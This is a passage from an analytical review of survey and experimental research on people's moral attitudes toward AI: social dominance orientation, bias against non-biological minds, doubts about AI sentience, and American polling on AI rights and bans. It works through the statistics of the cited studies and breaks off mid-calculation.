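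Either way, SDO on its own could produce only a weak correlation between speciesism and substratism, whereas it accounted for most of the link between racism and speciesism. Multiplying the correlation of 0.43 from the animal studies by the 0.16 found here gives about 0.07. If researchers find a much higher correlation between speciesism and substratism, something other than SDO must account for most of it.

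### Too few people with high scores

The study's most serious weakness is that its sample probably included few people who favour hierarchy on balance, so it mostly compared people who reject hierarchy strongly with people who reject it mildly. The average SDO score was 2.26 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.27, which puts the scale's midpoint almost 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

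Statisticians call this problem range restriction. A correlation depends on how much people differ, and it shrinks when a sample leaves out one end of the scale. (Among professional basketball players, height says little about scoring, because everyone is tall.) If *u* is the standard deviation in the whole population divided by the one in the sample, the usual correction is

corrected r = *u*r / √(1 + r²(*u*² − 1)).

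If the standard deviation of SDO among all Americans is 1.5, *u* is 1.18 and the correlation with substratism rises from 0.16 to 0.19, or to about 0.22 after also correcting for unreliable scales. Raising the correlation from 0.16 to the 0.42 that Caviola and colleagues found for speciesism would require a population standard deviation of about 3.6, but scores between 1 and 7 cannot have a standard deviation above 3. Even starting from 0.27, the top of the confidence interval, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.1, and scores spread evenly over the whole scale would give only 1.7. Range restriction alone therefore cannot plausibly explain why SDO predicted substratism so much less well than it predicts speciesism.

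This correction assumes that the relation is linear. If SDO is unrelated to moral concern for AI among people who dislike hierarchy but strongly related to it among those who favour hierarchy, a sample with few high scorers would miss the effect, and no formula could recover it. Testing this would require a survey with many more high scorers.

The moral circle result is another reason to be cautious about the weak results for AI. Only two of the twelve entities on that scale are machines. The others include a refugee, a person of a different religion, a chimpanzee and a chicken, and earlier research gives good reason to expect people high in SDO to care less about several of them. Yet the coefficient for SDO was −0.02. Either the shortened scale was too crude to detect the difference, or this sample was poorly suited to showing effects of SDO on anything. Pauketat and Anthis did not measure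 speciesism. If they had, and SDO had predicted it among the same 283 people, the weak results for AI would be more convincing.

The average could also hide opposite patterns in different groups. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, analysed answers about ChatGPT from 472 people in Serbia. Higher SDO was associated with more negative attitudes among men and more positive attitudes among women. Pauketat and Anthis controlled for gender, but this adjusts only for average differences between men and women and would not reveal opposite associations with SDO.

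The Serbian finding only weakly supports that possibility, because liking ChatGPT is different from thinking it deserves moral concern. Someone may find a chatbot useful because they feel they owe it nothing. Jovančević and colleagues also cite Pauketat and Anthis for the claim that SDO partly explains people's opinions about AI, which goes well beyond what the American survey showed.

### Politics and threat

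Political orientation was entered at the first step of the regressions and SDO at the third. Because the two are correlated, some of SDO's effect could have been attributed to political orientation.

This cannot have mattered much for two of the three outcomes. Conservatism had almost no relation to the breadth of people's moral circle or to the mind they attributed to future AI, so it could not have absorbed much of SDO's effect. The concern is more reasonable for moral exclusion, because conservatives excluded AI somewhat more (β = 0.17), although this fell just short of significance after correction (p = 0.055).

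A rough calculation shows how much politics might have hidden. Assume that SDO and conservatism correlate at 0.50, and ignore the other controls. With coefficients of 0.02 for SDO and a correlation of 0.17 between conservatism and moral exclusion, the correlation between SDO and moral exclusion before any adjustment would be

0.02 × (1 − 0.50²) + 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.10.

SDO would then share 1 percent of its variance with moral exclusion. In surveys of 283 people, a true correlation of that size would not be statistically significant about six times out of ten. Politics may therefore have hidden a small relationship, but probably not a large one.

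Feelings of threat were no better than SDO at predicting who would exclude AI from moral concern. Respondents who agreed more strongly with statements about threats such as robots causing job losses were not significantly more likely to do so (β = 0.06). The coefficient was 0.01 for threat to human identity, the worry that robots challenge what it means to be human.

Pauketat and Anthis also tested for curved relationships, in case moderate and strong threat have different effects. They found none for threats to jobs and safety but some for threats to identity, including one with moral exclusion. However, the identity-threat scale had a reliability of only 0.50. At that level, an observed correlation can be at most about 70 percent of the true one, even if the other measure is perfect, so little can be concluded from the weak result for identity threat.

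### Predictors that resemble the outcome

Substratism was the strongest predictor of moral exclusion, but this mostly shows that people answer similar questions consistently. Anyone who agrees with the substratism item that artificial beings always count for less than humans has already partly answered the moral exclusion item about whether fairness applies to artificial beings.

Ladak and colleagues developed the substratism questionnaire for an experiment in which it was one of the outcomes, measuring moral attitudes towards artificial entities. Pauketat and Anthis used the same kind of score to predict such attitudes. Both uses are legitimate, but because the predictor in the second overlaps with the outcome, it cannot explain why someone lacks concern for AI, and it inflates the total variance explained. The full set of predictors explained 70 percent of the variance in moral exclusion,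 and 20 percentage points of that came from the step that added substratism and the other attitudes to technology.

This kind of overlap varies in degree. Positive emotions towards AI include compassion and respect, which are close to moral concern. The questions on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human-like minds in other things, cover how much consciousness the average robot has, which is close to the questions about AI's mind. Yet anthropomorphism predicted only the mind and the value of feelings that people attributed to current AI, so similar content does not guarantee a strong result.

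Unlike the substratism items, the SDO items never mention machines, so it is fairer to compare SDO with other predictors that don't measure views on the moral treatment of AI. Global citizenship, which concerns involvement in world affairs, significantly predicted a wider moral circle, and science-fiction fan identity predicted most forms of concern for AI. SDO was a much weaker predictor than science-fiction fan identity for moral exclusion and the mind of future AI, and a much weaker predictor than global citizenship for the moral circle. Its weak results are therefore not due only to the comparison with substratism.

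### Where people place AI in the moral circle

Pauketat and Anthis also examined whether moral concern for AI is one attitude or several. They used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Each group is called a factor, and a question's loading shows how strongly it is related to that factor. They analysed 38 questions from eight of the outcomes, leaving out donations, and compared solutions with one to six factors. The six-factor solution fitted best, although one of the two measures of fit fell slightly short of the usual standard.

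One factor, which Pauketat and Anthis call practical consideration, combined fairness, campaigning, policies and the value of future AI's feelings. Three more covered the emotions of current AI, the emotions of future AI, and the ability of both to think. People evidently distinguish between AI's thinking and its feelings, and between the feelings of current AI and those future AI might have.

Of the two remaining factors, one covered moral concern for seven of the twelve entities: a neighbour, a person of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee and a chicken. The other, which Pauketat and Anthis call novel expansion, covered robots, AI and apple trees. People who cared more than average about refugees tended to care more about chickens too, but this was a poor predictor of whether they cared about robots.

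| Entity | Familiar beings | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Chicken | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Apple tree | 0.28 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| AI | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Robots and AI group only weakly with apple trees, because their loadings only just reach the 0.35 cutoff that Pauketat and Anthis used. They load slightly more strongly on practical consideration, which makes sense because its questions are all about machines. The finding that robots and AI have little in common with the familiar beings is firmer. A plausible reading is that most people think apple trees, robots and AI have no feelings, and that caring about them takes a different kind of generosity from caring about a refugee or a chimpanzee.

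This division may help explain why SDO was such a poor predictor. Most of the evidence for its influence concerns low-status people and animals, and both belong to the factor on which robots and AI hardly load. If people judge machines on other grounds, SDO could affect concern for refugees and chickens without affecting concern for machines. The factor analysis cannot confirm this, because it shows only which answers are correlated and did not include SDO.

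Respondents did not fall into distinct camps on AI either. Pauketat and Anthis sorted them into three clusters based on their answers and emotions, with 63 people high in concern, 110 in the middle and 110 low. However, one statistical test indicated two clusters and another indicated eight. The three clusters differed in degree on almost every measure. People who felt more warmly towards AI also saw more mind in it, valued its feelings more and supported its rights more.

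Participants gave away an average of 29 cents of their $2 bonus, mostly to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products. Participants who excluded AI more from moral concern gave slightly less (r = −0.15). Pauketat and Anthis think concern may spread from animals to AI, or from AI to animals, but the moral exclusion of AI and the amount given share only about 2 percent of their variance.

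## Bias against non-biological minds and other prejudices

The correlation of 0.16 between social dominance orientation (SDO) and substratism came from a single survey that used a questionnaire adapted from one about animals. In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat and three colleagues describe a newer scale and compare it with measures of other prejudices. They ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 people. Participants who scored high on the new scale mostly did not score high on other prejudices, though they should have if bias against machines were one more expression of a general tendency to look down on others.

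### Building the scale

In the first study, the researchers ran a factor analysis on answers to a large pool of candidate statements. A single factor described the answers best, so one substratism score can summarize them with little loss of information, and the researchers could cut the pool to eight items.

Some items will seem to belong together in any one sample by chance, so the second and third studies tested the eight items on new samples. The single factor appeared again in both.

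These two studies also found that substratism correlated with some AI-related beliefs and behaviours, including how threatening people find AI and how much they interact with it. It correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying causes.

The correlation with threat may be compatible with the 2022 survey, even though feelings of threat barely predicted who would exclude AI from moral concern in that survey. Pauketat and Anthis entered threat and substratism in the same step of their regressions. If the two are correlated, the coefficient for threat leaves out whatever predictive power it shares with substratism, so it could be near zero even if threat correlates with excluding AI. It is also unclear whether fear of AI leads people to devalue it, or whether people who already think little of machines are quicker to believe the worst of them.

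In the last two studies, people with higher substratism scores gave humans and animals more priority over AIs, both in moral dilemmas and when deciding which charities should receive donations. The scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The result for animals shows that substratism is more than a belief that humans come first. Someone who campaigns against factory farming could score very low on speciesism and very high on substratism without contradicting herself, because she may think that moral worth depends on being a living creature. But none of these outcomes concerns control over AI, and someone who would save a dog before a chatbot may not want stricter rules for AI.

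### Why a weak correlation matters

Psychologists who publish a new scale have to show that it measures something existing scales do not, a property called discriminant validity. A new anxiety questionnaire that correlated at 0.9 with an established depression questionnaire, for example, would probably be measuring depression. The substratism scale correlates weakly with measures of other prejudices, which its developers treat as evidence of discriminant validity. They conclude that substratism has some psychological explanations of its own.

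The same correlations are bad news for the claim that one disposition to rank beings lies behind all these biases. The same multiplication as in the animal studies shows why. Suppose that two prejudices against human groups correlate at 0.49 only because both depend equally on a single root. Each must then correlate with the root at 0.70, since 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. If substratism correlates at only 0.10 with each of them, its own correlation with the root is

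0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14.

The root would then account for about half the variance in each of the two prejudices, but only 2 percent in substratism. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any set of biases. If one bias hardly correlates with the others, whatever the others have in common can explain little of it.

Opposite effects could still cancel out. A preference for hierarchy might lead people to rank machines low, but also to admire the companies that build them. The researchers also report their result for other prejudices and their causes as a group, so applying it to SDO is an inference. It is a reasonable one because SDO is the best-known candidate for such a cause, and the earlier figure of 0.16 supports it.

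An experiment on sharing also gives little sign of a special hostility to machines. People are known to favour others who resemble them in trivial ways, such as having made a similar guess about the number of dots in a picture. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, 500 people divided resources among human and AI agents that had supposedly made such guesses. The researchers expected more discrimination against the AI agents, but participants divided the resources unequally in much the same way whether the agents were human or AI. This may be because the task did not require anyone to decide whether the recipient could feel.

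### Concern for animals and concern for AI

People who care more about animals tend to care more about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) asked a representative sample of Americans in 2021 about matching statements on animals, the environment and sentient AI, such as "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle". Respondents who showed more moral consideration for one of the three tended to show more for the others. Vegans also showed more moral consideration for AI than other respondents.

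On average, people placed AI well below animals and the environment. Whether a statement was about AI, animals or the environment accounted for roughly 24 percent of the variance in answers about the moral circle. Concern for AI and concern for animals can still be positively correlated, because someone who ranks machines far below chickens may care more about both than other people do.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern for one kind of being may spill over to another. The survey's wording could also explain the correlation. The statements about animals and AI are almost identical, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given, which alone would produce a positive correlation. The result for vegans is harder to explain this way, because diet is not a matter of agreeing with a statement, but that result probably rests on a small number of people.

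The correlation may also be too low because Pauketat and colleagues counted "No opinion" answers as the midpoint of the scale. About 17 percent of answers to the statements on the treatment of sentient AI were "No opinion", compared with 4 percent for the statements on animals. Someone with strong feelings about animals and no opinion on AI would appear lukewarm about AI, which weakens the measured correlation.

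The 2022 factor analysis seems to suggest the opposite, because concern for robots and AI had little in common with concern for refugees, chimpanzees and chickens. But the AIMS statements specified that the AI was sentient, while the moral circle questions in the other survey did not. People who extend their concern to anything that can suffer would include a sentient AI but might leave out an ordinary robot.

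Ladak and colleagues' perspective-taking experiments allow a closer comparison of speciesism and substratism. In one, 271 Americans read about the life of a pig on a factory farm and filled in the Speciesism Scale. In the other, 273 read about an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. Its owners made it work in a factory under unpleasant conditions and shut it down when it became obsolete. These participants filled in the earlier, six-item substratism scale.

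| | Pig and speciesism | Emulation and substratism |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Average moral concern for the being (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Correlation of bias with that concern | −0.62 | −0.67 |
| Correlation of bias with empathy while reading | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| Correlation of bias with felt closeness to the being | −0.35 | −0.49 |

Speciesism and substratism are both lower among people who felt compassion for the individual they had just read about, and substratism is somewhat more closely related to that feeling. Different participants filled in the two scales, so the experiments cannot show whether people who hold one bias also tend to hold the other.

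Ladak and colleagues found tentative evidence that concern for AI is fairly separate from concern for other things. They told some participants to imagine how the pig or the emulation felt, and others to stay objective. The instructions made no overall difference to moral attitudes, but imagining the being's feelings was associated with greater empathy and a greater sense of closeness, which were in turn associated with more moral concern. The researchers then controlled for how much concern people expressed for other things, such as dogs, trees and their own families. This reduced the associations by about a third for the pig but barely changed them for the emulation, even though the other things then included farmed pigs. Extra sympathy for the pig was therefore partly sympathy in general, while extra sympathy for the emulation was mostly specific to artificial minds. The evidence is indirect,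 because the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less empathy.

### Doubt that digital minds can feel

People may also have little moral concern for AI because they do not believe it feels anything. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) notes that people often treat sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences, as the main or only basis of moral concern. The earlier literature review by Harris and Anthis found that people showed more concern for AI when they saw a mind in it or when it responded verbally to harm.

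Describing more impressive machines does little to change this belief. In the five experiments of *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined meeting future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, they remained deeply sceptical that such systems would be conscious. This complicates the case that people are biased against AI because of what it is made of. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues start from the observation that people show little concern for AI even when researchers describe it as indistinguishable from humans. But respondents who think the machine feels nothing have a reason to withhold concern other than a moral preference for biological beings. In a summary of the same studies for EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a psychology conference programme, the team writes only that this bias "may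 be substratism".

Researchers tried to separate the two explanations in an online study of persuasion by a language model. They recruited 400 Americans and kept 397, matched to the population by age, gender and politics. Participants read about future "digital humans", computer simulations of people with bodies and brains copied in exact detail. They were told that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological ones. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales where 100 meant equal to a typical human.

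Next, half of them discussed digital humans with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and the other half discussed chimpanzees with it. The researchers had instructed the model to argue that harming the being in question was as bad as harming a human. After four exchanges, participants saw their original ratings and could change them.

| Rating (human = 100) | Chimpanzee, before | Chimpanzee, after | Digital human, before | Digital human, after |
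|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm one | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Many participants evidently rejected the description they were given, since the average rating gave digital humans only about half the human capacity to suffer. The standard deviation was 36.5, larger than the 29 that would result if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many people must therefore have answered near one end of the scale or the other, and the typical respondent probably didn't think digital humans have half the human capacity to suffer.

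The researchers conclude that doubt about sentience is the main reason for the low concern, with pure substratism playing a lesser part. Their own figures suggest a more even split. In a regression across both kinds of being, each extra point of capacity to suffer went with 0.65 more points of harm, and each extra point of intelligence with 0.12. Before the conversation, the different ratings of chimpanzees' and digital humans' minds would therefore predict a difference in harm of

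0.65 × (87.3 − 53.7) + 0.12 × (57.2 − 76.6) ≈ 19.5 points.

The actual difference was 39.5 points, so beliefs about minds account for about half of it. The other half could be pure substratism, but some of it is probably attenuation, because people answer sliders imprecisely. If each point of suffering really added a full point of harm, beliefs about minds would explain almost 80 percent of the difference.

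The effect of the conversation fits the same estimate. Ratings of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose by 10 points and ratings of their intelligence by 3.7, which should raise the harm rating by about 6.9 points. The harm rating rose by 12.5 points, so these changes account for a little over half of the increase. The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a change passes through another variable. They attribute 5.9 points of the change in harm ratings for chimpanzees to changed beliefs about suffering, but only 0.6 points for digital humans. They probably swapped the two figures, because the harm ratings for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points. If so, changed beliefs about suffering explain just under half of the increase for digital humans, which agrees with the other results.

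The size of the increase is less certain. Participants knew what the model was arguing for, and were then shown their old answers and invited to revise them, so some may have changed their ratings to be agreeable. The comparison group does not rule this out, because its members had discussed the other being and nobody had pressed them to change their minds about this one. The researchers planned to question participants again after a month to see whether the changes lasted.

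Doubt about sentience could also explain why substratism is only weakly related to other prejudices. A person can despise immigrants while accepting that they feel pain. Bias against machines may stem largely from the belief that they feel no pain, and people who dislike hierarchy can hold that belief too.

### Prejudice or factual judgement

Calling substratism a prejudice implies that what a mind is made of should not matter morally. Many specialists think the material should not affect whether a mind can exist either. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, thought that digital minds are possible in principle. Some argued that the brain is special because of how it functions, not what it is made of, and some called the opposite view implausibly parochial. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview with Lucius Caviola about the survey, mentions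 an estimate of 90 percent that digital minds are possible in principle. Experts who agree to answer questions about digital minds may be unusually open to them, but the gap between them and the public is large.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews imagine a robot that passes every behavioural and cognitive test that a real rat passes, with a brain that reproduces the rat's brain neuron for neuron. They argue that anyone who accepts certain signs as evidence of pain in the rat would be inconsistent to reject the same signs in the robot. The philosopher Kathinka Evers replies, on a blog run by CRB, a research ethics centre at Uppsala University, that the change from carbon to silicon may need more attention than they give it.

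Others share Evers's caution. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living biological systems rather than to computation, according to the forum post *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies the many reasons scholars have given for doubting digital consciousness, though its authors disagree about how good those reasons are. If Seth is right, being made of silicon is evidence that a system feels nothing, and giving it less moral weight for that reason is not prejudice.

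A factual belief can still serve a prejudice. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) points out that developers, politicians and consumers would all have an incentive to deny that AI is sentient if admitting it were expensive. The persuasion study does not settle whether people hold their doubts in good faith. Participants' views changed, which suggests that the doubts are not fixed, but they changed in response to a skilled advocate rather than new evidence about minds.

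The charity decisions that Caviola and colleagues studied suggest a better test, because beliefs about suffering could not explain why chimpanzees received less than disabled humans. For AI, researchers could look only at people who accept that a digital human can suffer as much as anyone else, and see how bad they think it is to harm one. If these people rate it well below 100, the remaining difference is much better evidence of substratism in the strict sense.

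Doubt about whether AI can feel also doesn't justify everything that some people who score high on substratism believe. The philosophers Sebo and Long argue that humans owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, given the evidence, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. On this view, a person who thinks an AI is unlikely to feel may give its interests less weight, but must still give them some. The AIMS survey measured substratism with two statements. One was that artificial beings always count for less than humans. Someone unsure about sentience could reasonably agree that they count for less, but would need more confidence to agree that they always do. The other was "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to". A person who agrees with this must be almost certain that no such being could ever feel anything,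 or must think that it would not matter if one did.

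## National surveys on AI rights and restrictions

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, based on a survey of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. This is the newest published wave of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the source of the earlier comparison between concern for animals and concern for AI. In 2023, AIMS found that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. If the same attitude led people to restrict AI and to deny it moral standing, few people should support both legal rights and a ban.

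The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, runs the survey. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran a further wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

### Respondents and wording

| Wave | Dates | People | Support for a ban on sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| 2023 | April to May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
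| 2023 supplement | May to July 2023 | 1,099 | 69% |
| 2024 | November to December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |

Respondents come from the online panels of Ipsos and other survey companies, which fill quotas for age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weight the answers to match the census more closely. Each sample resembles the population on those characteristics but consists of people who signed up to answer surveys. The researchers recruit new people for each wave, so AIMS can measure changes in the national average but not in any one person's views.

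With samples of this size, sampling error alone can shift a percentage by about three points in either direction. The rise from 58 to 66 percent is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 62 to 66 could be.

The item on the ban reads "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and the item on rights reads "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". Respondents saw a definition of sentience that gave happiness and suffering as examples. The published percentages include people who only "somewhat agree" as supporters and exclude everyone who answered "No opinion".

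A ban on sentient AI limits what can be created, and someone can want one for the AI's own sake. Pauketat and colleagues took the idea partly from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called in 2021 for a moratorium on synthetic phenomenology (artificial conscious experience) because of the suffering it might involve. Their report on the first wave lists the ban among policies that people might support to benefit sentient AI.

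Many supporters probably have reasons other than worry about suffering machines. The researchers average this item with two others, which cover bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Someone who worries about suffering machines has no particular reason to oppose either technology. Yet the three-item scale has a reliability of 0.87, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.69. Some of this consistency must come from the statements' identical opening words. The rest suggests that many respondents dislike mixing people and machines, or distrust futuristic technology in general.

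Support for protecting sentient AI falls as the commitment grows. In 2021, 75 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48 percent agreed that they belong in the moral circle, but about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues today. Respondents were also more willing to have governments and companies fund research on protecting sentient AIs than to join a demonstration.

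One of the six items that measure concern for how people treat AI is "Re-programming sentient robots/AIs without their consent is wrong". Opposition to a basic form of operational control therefore counts as moral concern, and a respondent who cares about AI but wants engineers to be able to correct it would score lower.

### Which rights people would grant

The term "legal rights" is as ambiguous as "ban", because respondents may take it to mean anything from protection against torture to the right to vote. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people online about particular rights. Participants were more willing to grant robots basic rights, such as access to energy and updates, than social and political rights, such as voting and owning property. Their willingness also depended on what they believed robots could think and feel, now or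 in future.

The basic rights on this list would require people to give up very little. An owner who charges a robot and updates its software is maintaining a useful machine, so someone could grant both rights and still regard the robot as property. The rights to vote and own property would give robots a share in power. These are the rights that people who prefer hierarchy have most reason to refuse, but many people who dislike hierarchy would refuse them too.

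People express more sympathy for AI when questions are conditional. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) report on the 2023 AIMS supplement, which focused on risk and safety. They asked what people would owe a large language model that developed the capacity to suffer. Most respondents agreed that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", and about half agreed that "we must respect their personhood". Many of the same respondents may doubt that a model will ever be able to suffer.

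*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience, though support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create such systems and what rights they should have. Majorities in both groups wanted developers to adopt safeguards now against the risks such systems could pose.

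### How many people want both rights and a ban

When two groups add up to more than 100 percent of a sample, some people must belong to both. If 38 percent support legal rights for sentient AI and 69 percent support a ban on creating it, the smallest possible overlap is

38 + 69 − 100 = 7 percent.

Even if the 62 percent of respondents who do not support rights all wanted the ban, another 7 percent would have to support both rights and the ban.

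This calculation works only if the same people answered both questions, and they evidently did not. The main 2023 wave found 62 percent support for the ban on sentient AI, so the 69 percent must come from the supplement, which had its own sample of 1,099. The 38 percent fits the main wave, which asked about rights for sentient AI. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis dropped the word "sentient" from that question in the supplement. If both figures come from the main wave, the smallest possible overlap is 38 + 62 − 100, or zero.

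The "No opinion" answers weaken the calculation further. In 2021, an average of 15 percent of respondents gave this answer to the items on bans, and 18 percent to the group of items that includes legal rights. If the shares were similar in 2023, about 31 percent of all respondents supported rights and 53 percent supported the ban. These add up to 84 percent, or about 90 percent with the supplement's higher figure for the ban. The total would have to exceed 100 percent to guarantee an overlap, so anywhere from none to 31 percent of respondents could have wanted both.

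The method works better for two limits on creating AI that the same people were asked about in the supplement. Among those with an opinion, 69 percent supported the ban on sentient AI and 63 percent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If 15 percent had no opinion on each, about 59 and 54 percent of all respondents supported the two bans, so at least 12 percent must have supported both.

Support for banning sentient AI was seven points higher in the supplement than in the main wave, although the wording was the same and the surveys were only weeks apart. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap this large. The supplement included questions about human extinction and AI safety, so respondents may have been thinking about danger when they reached the question about the ban. News about AI between the two surveys could also have contributed. The level of support a national survey finds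 can depend noticeably on its other questions.

### What a correlation adds

Totals leave the overlap open because they do not show how the two answers go together in the same person. A correlation supplies the missing information. For two yes-or-no questions, with *p* and *q* as the shares of people who answer yes to each, the overlap is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With 38 percent for rights and 62 percent for the ban, the share of people who want both is 0.236 × (1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two answers, if everyone has an opinion on both. If the answers are uncorrelated, 24 percent of people want both, or 62 percent of those who want rights. If the correlation is −0.20, the overlap falls to 19 percent, or half of those who want rights. The overlap is zero only if the correlation is −1.

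The AIMS results on this relationship differ between surveys. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between moral consideration of sentient AI and caution, their name for the average answer on the three bans. But more cautious respondents expected AI welfare to matter less as a social issue in the future, and thought there would be less need for advocacy on AI's behalf.

In the supplement, caution about AI and concern for its treatment were more clearly opposed. Caution, feelings of threat and belief in existential risk (the risk that AI will wipe out humanity) correlated positively with one another. All three correlated negatively with concern for the treatment of AI, positive emotions towards it, trust in it and how much mind people attributed to language models. People who felt more cautious and threatened were also less likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AI.

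Pauketat and colleagues conclude from this that in every wave, more caution went with less moral consideration. That overstates the earlier evidence, because they reported no such correlation in 2021 apart from the two forecasts. In the main 2023 wave, they found that the average feeling of threat had risen significantly since 2021, while average support for AI's interests had fallen slightly, possibly by chance. Both averages can shift this way without any individual becoming both more threatened and less supportive.

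The change in wording may explain some of the difference between the surveys. Most of the supplement's questions about treatment were about AI in general, while the 2021 questions were about sentient AI. A person who fears AI may feel little warmth towards a chatbot and still accept that a being that can suffer deserves protection. Wording cannot explain all of the difference, because the bill of rights in the supplement was for sentient AI.

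The true correlation between support for bans and support for rights may also be more negative than these surveys suggest. Both sets of statements begin with "I support", so respondents who tend to agree with any statement would push the correlation upwards and could hide a modest negative one.

Another item, "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", is closer to the idea of domination. Computer scientist Joanna Bryson's essay on robots as slaves inspired the item. Most respondents agreed with it in 2021, and agreement was higher among people who felt more threatened by AI. In the supplement, however, subservience had no clear relation to either the group of risk attitudes or the group of moral ones. If the wish to keep machines below humans came from a general tendency to discount other beings, those who agreed should also have shown less moral concern.

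A single survey item can easily miss a modest relationship, especially when most people agree with the item. Many respondents may also take "subservient" to mean only that a product should do what its owner asks. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the bolder claim, because it concerns an explicit preference for human superiority, not just a wish for safety.

### Forecasts of how people will treat sentient AI

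*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) examines what Americans expect to happen if sentient AI becomes widespread. It combines the main survey waves of 2021 and 2023, with 2,401 respondents in total. Respondents imagined such a future and rated six statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Three were about whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AI cruelly or use AI as a research subject. The other three were about whether AI welfare would be an important social issue, whether advocacy for AI rights would be necessary and whether it would be important to reduce the percentage of unhappy AIs.

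The researchers then ran a regression for each forecast. The predictors included feelings of threat, support for the three bans, mind perception, political orientation, age, education, religion, diet, exposure to AI, anthropomorphism and techno-animism. The researchers call support for the bans "policy attitudes", but the scale covers only limits on creation, not operational control or the regulation of developers.

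The table below gives the average forecast and the standardised coefficients (β). Asterisks mark coefficients that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Conservatism is a measure of political orientation, with higher scores meaning more conservative.

| Forecast | Average (1 to 5) | Threat | Support for bans | Mind perception | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
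| AI used as research subjects | 3.43 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21* | −0.06* |
| AI exploited for labour | 3.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15* | −0.07* |
| Important to reduce AI unhappiness | 3.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.20* | −0.11* |
| AI welfare an important issue | 2.94 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.20* | −0.09* |
| Advocacy for AI rights necessary | 2.93 | −0.06* | −0.03 | 0.18* | −0.11* |
| AI treated cruelly | 2.79 | 0.05* | 0.05* | 0.14* | −0.07* |

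Threat and support for bans are very weak predictors of all the forecasts. Mind perception is roughly three to ten times stronger than threat, depending on the forecast. The full models explain from 12 percent of the variance for exploitation to 40 percent for advocacy, and threat and support for bans can account for hardly any of it.

Someone who expects people to treat AI cruelly may dread it, welcome it or have a low opinion of people. The answers fit dread better than approval, because respondents who expected more cruelty also saw more need for advocacy (r = 0.60) and thought it more important to reduce AI unhappiness (r = 0.55). If they approved of the cruelty, these correlations should be negative.

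Liberals expected more cruelty than conservatives did, and vegans expected less than meat-eaters did, though the sample contained very few vegans. Yet in AIMS data, both liberals and vegans show more moral consideration for AI. Here too, greater concern for AI can evidently go with expecting either more cruelty or less.

Responses to the three statements about social issues are less purely predictions, because whether advocacy will be "necessary" or reducing unhappiness "important" is partly a question about what ought to happen. The negative coefficient for threat on advocacy is therefore the best evidence in the analysis that people who fear AI care less about its interests, but the effect is small. Each extra point on the seven-point threat scale was associated with an advocacy rating 0.05 points lower, so the most threatened respondents would score only about 0.3 points below the least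 threatened, other things being equal.

Support for bans had no significant coefficient for advocacy, but this partly reflects what the researchers controlled for. Before any adjustment, support for bans correlated with the advocacy forecast at −0.14. Threat correlated with it at −0.18, and threat and support for bans correlated with each other at 0.47. Holding only threat constant gives

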